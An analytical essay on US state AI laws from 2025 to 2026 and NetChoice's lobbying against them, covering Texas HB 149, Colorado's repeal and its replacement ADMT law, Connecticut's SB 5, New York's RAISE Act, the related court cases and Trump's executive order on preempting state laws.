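Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted law has no separate clause on political viewpoints. Instead, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights, which is much harder to prove. The law has no general definition of intent, but it largely resolves NetChoice's concern about users by providing that a company is not liable because somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. Redrafting could not meet the patchwork objection, since any Texas law would add to the number of state laws. These outcomes suited NetChoice, but other groups also lobbied on the bill, and NetChoice's testimony can't be shown to have caused them.

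The enacted law does very little for job applicants. It prohibits using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If the Denver employer moved to Dallas and its program accidentally marked down older applicants, the employer would not break this law, though it could still break federal employment law. It also would not have to tell applicants about the program, because the law requires such disclosure only from government agencies and health care providers.

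### *Moody v. NetChoice*

NetChoice's objection to the viewpoint clause rested on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the US Supreme Court decided in July 2024. The case concerned two 2021 laws. Texas's HB 20 barred the largest social media platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida's law restricted moderation in other ways. NetChoice and another trade group challenged both laws as unconstitutional on their face, meaning in general and not only as applied to particular services. One appeals court upheld the Texas law, and another blocked most of Florida's.

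The Supreme Court unanimously set aside both rulings and sent the cases back. To strike down a law on its face under the First Amendment, a court must compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at feeds such as Facebook's, and had not considered how the laws would apply to direct messages or online marketplaces, for example. The Court did not strike down either law, though NetChoice calls the decision a "victory".

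NetChoice did win on an important principle. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its content rules. A state may not override those choices just to get what it considers a better balance of views. She thought the Texas law was unlikely to survive as applied to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, dismissed this part of the opinion as non-binding because the Court did not need it to decide the case. Lower courts are still likely to take it seriously because it came from a majority.

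The decision therefore gives NetChoice a strong argument against any rule that would stop a platform from using AI to remove posts for their political views. The argument is weaker where an AI system makes the choices itself. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform is still expressing itself if it leaves an AI model to decide which posts are hateful. The Court also did not decide whether a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech. The ruling offers little help against a ban on discrimination by hiring software, which involves no feed of posts.

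### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, addressed a different danger, critical harm from the most capable AI models. It covered the few companies that spend more than $100 million on training such models. They would have to publish a plan for preventing critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. NetChoice wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul opposing the bill. Arguing that existing law is enough would be harder here than for hiring, because no state then required developers to publish such plans or report such incidents.

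Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it. The agreed version is closer to a California law from that September. It keeps the published plans and the 72-hour reports but drops the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

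## Colorado repeals its law and Connecticut passes one, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Governor Polis called Colorado's legislature into a special session, partly to change the 2024 act before it took effect the following February. On the day the session opened, NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, and 19 other signatories, most of them from free-market think tanks, asked the state to delay the act until August 2027. In their letter, TechFreedom's *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), they called the 18-month delay a "short pause". They argued that a state task force had found key terms unclear, including "substantial factor", and that the attorney general needed time to write detailed rules. They also argued, as Szabo had in 2024, that "in most cases, current law already protects consumers."

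### Why the delay was only five months

Legislators had four competing bills. Two would have repealed all or nearly all of the act, a third would have confined it to employment and public safety, and the fourth, by Rodriguez, would have replaced it with a law centred on disclosure. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists hired to shape Rodriguez's bill.

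By Sunday night, leading Democrats thought they had a deal. Rodriguez had given up a requirement that deployers send a rejected person a list of the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced the decision. But his bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so that someone who proved discrimination could recover all the damages from either company. During the debate he removed exceptions that would have protected companies in some circumstances, and the technology industry revolted. He withdrew the liability amendment on Monday, too late to save the deal. He then replaced the whole bill with one that delayed the start of the 2024 act to 30 June 2026.

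A rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the vendor's model or the employer's settings caused the harm. Joint liability would have spared her from having to find out, but it could also have made a vendor pay for an employer's misuse. In Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce warned of "higher legal risks for all businesses", and Rodriguez complained that the technology industry would rather go back to the original act than accept the compromise.

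NetChoice got less than a third of the delay it had asked for. Simon took the outcome as proof that the act was resilient, because its duties had not changed. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) warned that the industry now had another session to weaken the act or have it repealed, and the legislature repealed it in that session.

### xAI's lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block the act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The US Department of Justice also intervened in the case. NetChoice applauded the suit, calling it a challenge to "mandates on editorial discretion and extraterritorial regulation". In NetChoice's statement, its director of policy, Patrick Hedger, accused Colorado of forcing "ideological conformity" onto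 private platforms.

The statement makes two constitutional arguments. The first, based on *Moody v. NetChoice*, is that building an AI system involves editorial judgments, so a state compels speech when it makes developers adjust outputs to its own idea of fairness. This argument hardly fits the act's duty of care, which concerned discrimination that other laws already forbid. The duty to publish a website statement about a system's risks is closer to compelled speech, though courts are more lenient when a state requires factual and uncontroversial disclosures about a commercial service.

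NetChoice also argued that the act reached developers with no presence in Colorado and so violated the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, which applied even to pigs raised in other states.

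No court has ruled on these arguments in xAI's case, as far as the record shows. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that on 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that stopped Colorado from enforcing the act during the litigation. Such an order does not settle whether a law is constitutional. On 14 May, Polis signed the act's replacement. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the 2024 act appears to have remained law after 30 June, with its enforcement suspended. That may be why the case was still going in October, as reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

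### What the new Colorado law kept

Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, this time with several Republicans among the co-sponsors. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of high-risk AI systems. ADMT processes personal data to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about someone. The bill's duties apply if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

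Colorado's legislature dropped the duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for a risk management programme, impact assessments, website statements and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It kept most of the duties to inform people and to let them contest a decision.

At the Denver employer with 200 staff described earlier, the recruiter relies on the program's ranking to decide whom to interview, so the program is covered even if she sometimes overrules it. The vendor must still give the employer documents on intended uses, training data, known limitations and human review, but it no longer has to describe how it tested the program for bias. The employer must tell applicants about the program beforehand, which it can do with a prominent link near the application form.

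If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the program played. It must also tell her how to find out the program's name and the sources of its data. She can have factual errors corrected, but not her score. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision, looks at the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the ranking. The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 act required it if technically feasible.

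If the program marks down older applicants, though, the new law doesn't require anyone to look for this pattern or report it. An applicant who suspects it can still sue under existing discrimination law, and she at least knows from the notice that software was involved. The legislature has in effect accepted Szabo's view that existing law should deal with discrimination, but rejected his preference for voluntary disclosure.

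The old exemption for small deployers is gone, so a company with 30 employees now has the same duties as one with 200. Most of the paperwork that the exemption excused them from is gone too.

The dispute over liability ended in a compromise. In a claim under state discrimination law, the court will hold the vendor and the employer each responsible for their share of the fault, and the vendor is liable only if the employer used the program as intended. The new law also voids contract clauses that shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of the technology to the other party. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) said AI vendor contracts needed immediate review as a result.

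Enforcement of the new law looks thin. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year, enough for less than half a post, although the law is in force for only half of that year. Virginia's planners had expected the attorney general there to need three more staff.

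### NetChoice's comments on the rules

The new law requires the attorney general, Phil Weiser, to adopt rules on disclosure and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, and lets him clarify "materially influence". Hedger sent NetChoice's (2026) comments on 13 July, before any draft existed. They are more constructive than NetChoice's letters asking for vetoes, and are mostly about how narrowly Weiser should read the law.

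Hedger argued that software should count only if the decision-maker "substantially relies" on its output. That test is much stricter than the statute, under which anything more than a trivial factor can qualify. One of his proposed indicators, whether the outcome would plausibly have been different without the software, fits the text better.

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August and asked the public to choose between two tests for when an output is trivial. The Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州將辦AI監管聽證會 聚焦就業工具與隱私保護* (林, 2026) describes both. Under the first, an output is trivial only if its effect is insignificant or incidental; it is not enough that other factors mattered more. Under the second, an output can be trivial if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*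 says the choice decides whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. Under the first test but not the second, the law would probably cover a recruiter who glances at a score and then studies the whole application.

An interim draft of 6 October adopted the second test, which is closer to what Hedger wanted. The draft also presumes material influence if the software's output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed that output and the decision matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the review was independent, and only the employer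 has the records to prove it.

Hedger also asked that a company selling general-purpose technology not become a "developer" just because a customer sets it up to make such decisions. The statute already provides most of this protection, since a developer must provide documents only where someone marketed, configured or sold the technology for that use.

He wanted disclosure notices to explain the decision without exposing trade secrets or model weights, and to contain only factual and uncontroversial statements. The statute protects trade secrets, but the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require more than he had suggested. An employer would have to give specific reasons for a rejection, not just cite its internal standards, and disclose any score that was among the main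 reasons. This would restore the explanation of reasons that the 2024 act required and the new statute leaves out.

His position on human review is the least convincing. He was right that a reviewer need not audit the software, and the phrase "commercially reasonable" leaves room to consider cost. But he listed the volume of decisions among the factors that should limit the duty. An employer that used software to reject thousands of people would then have one of the best excuses for not reviewing their cases, even though a faulty program would do the most harm at such an employer.

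At a public hearing on 26 October, business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Weiser's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but Crenshaw wanted a binding grace period, ideally twelve months. No final rules had appeared by early December, less than a month before the law's effective date.

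### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut's first broad AI bill, SB 2 of 2024, died when the session ended. A committee approved a second SB 2 in March 2025 (Connecticut General Assembly, *Joint Favorable Report*, 2025). The Senate amended it heavily after Governor Ned Lamont's administration objected, but it did not become law either.

The 2026 bill, SB 5, regulated the most capable AI models and companion chatbots, and required employers to tell applicants about automated hiring tools. It also set up training programmes, which NetChoice supported. Hedger opposed the rest of the bill in NetChoice's (2026) testimony of 3 March. On 6 May, after the legislature had passed the bill, he asked Lamont to veto it.

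Hedger called several provisions unconstitutionally vague. The March version restricted companion chatbots for minors if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that they were "capable of" certain behaviour, such as putting validation of the user ahead of accuracy. This objection was sound, because almost any chatbot is capable of that. By May he was objecting to other phrases, including "reasonable measures" and "manipulative technique". His complaint about "reasonable measures" is weaker, since courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. He also objected that the bill defined catastrophic risk without a probability threshold, though the definition did require the risk to be "foreseeable and material".

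Hedger's claim that the hiring provisions duplicated existing law had support from a February 2026 memorandum in which Connecticut's attorney general explained that the state's discrimination, consumer and privacy laws all apply to AI. Hedger pointed out that the privacy act already lets people correct their data and opt out of some automated profiling, and requires companies to assess risky profiling. This is a better argument than citing the ban on discrimination again, because these duties resemble those in the bill. But the privacy act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so the act does little for job applicants.

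The most specific prediction in NetChoice's (2026) veto letter was about a clause that stops employers accused of discrimination from using their reliance on an AI tool as a defense. Hedger expected lawyers to read this as stopping employers from citing a tested, audited tool as evidence of good faith. He predicted that employers would then drop anti-bias software and return to human screening, which, as he correctly noted, has its own record of disparate impact. He offered no evidence that employers would react this way. The clause can also be read more narrowly, to mean that using a tool is no excuse in itself but an employer may still show that the tool is valid for the job. Colorado's new law contains a similar clause, which Hedger did not mention in his July comments there.

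Lamont does not seem to have vetoed the bill as requested. Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported in June that Connecticut had enacted new laws on AI and privacy. According to Mills, the first duties under the state's "CART Act", which is almost certainly SB 5, begin on 1 October. One of the new duties is that employers must disclose in the formal notice of a mass layoff whether AI played a part.

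### Do the state laws conflict?

Hedger told Lamont that SB 5 would worsen a patchwork in which many obligations "directly conflict with one another". His examples were Connecticut's rules for the largest models, Colorado's for high-risk systems, Texas's bans on certain purposes and California's labelling of AI-generated content. These mostly concern different activities, and he named no case in which obeying one law would mean breaking another. His description of Colorado's rules became outdated eight days later, when Polis signed the new law.

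A fairer test compares two states that regulate the same thing. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's law with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any size, including nonprofits | Those above thresholds such as about $28 million in yearly revenue |
| Software covered | Output materially influences the decision | Output decides without real human involvement |
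| Notice beforehand | Short public notice | Detailed notice, including any right to opt out |
| After a rejection | Explanation within 30 days, correction, human review | Information on request; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions for some hiring tools |

An employer in both California and Colorado could obey both states' rules in the table. If its recruiter properly weighs each application, California's rules would not apply, and the employer would only need to follow Colorado's. If its software rejects people automatically, the employer could send everyone California's longer notice, add the information Colorado requires, and follow up with Colorado's explanation.

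The differences still cost the employer money, because it needs a lawyer to apply two definitions to the same program and must maintain two procedures for people who complain. This burden is heavier for small firms, as Hedger said, although California exempts many of them. Legislators can reduce it by accepting notices that satisfy another state's law, as Colorado already does for federal credit notices that meet Colorado's requirements.

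The industry's opposition also helped create the patchwork of state laws. Colorado and Connecticut had planned to pass the same law in 2024. Each later veto or rewrite that NetChoice and others asked for made a common text less likely.

### What the December 2025 order can do

Hedger's other reason for waiting was that the federal government would soon replace the state laws. He relied on an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It requires the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers burdensome. It also directs agencies to use some federal grants to pressure states with such laws, and calls for federal legislation to preempt those laws.

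A president can order all of this without Congress, within the limits that existing statutes set on grants. The Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado dispute shows how much pressure such a policy can bring. But an order cannot cancel a state law. Preemption requires a federal statute, a valid rule under one, or a conflict with the Constitution. If a state resists, a court has to decide. In 2025 Congress removed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Oduro notes that Polis had supported the ban. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the administration was still singling out Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law in a proposal against state AI laws. Colorado had voted to repeal that law two months earlier.

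Szabo had objected in 2024 that Biden's order on AI usurped the power of Congress, on the principle that Congress should settle questions of such economic importance. By that standard, a governor had no duty to defer to Trump's order, and the statute Hedger asked Lamont to wait for did not yet exist. Hedger's reliance on the order does not flatly contradict Szabo, because Hedger never claimed that the order itself displaces state law and treated it as a sign of legislation to come. Biden's order also required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, while Trump's places no duties on companies. But both orders consist mostly of instructions to federal agencies, and Szabo did not exempt those from his objection.
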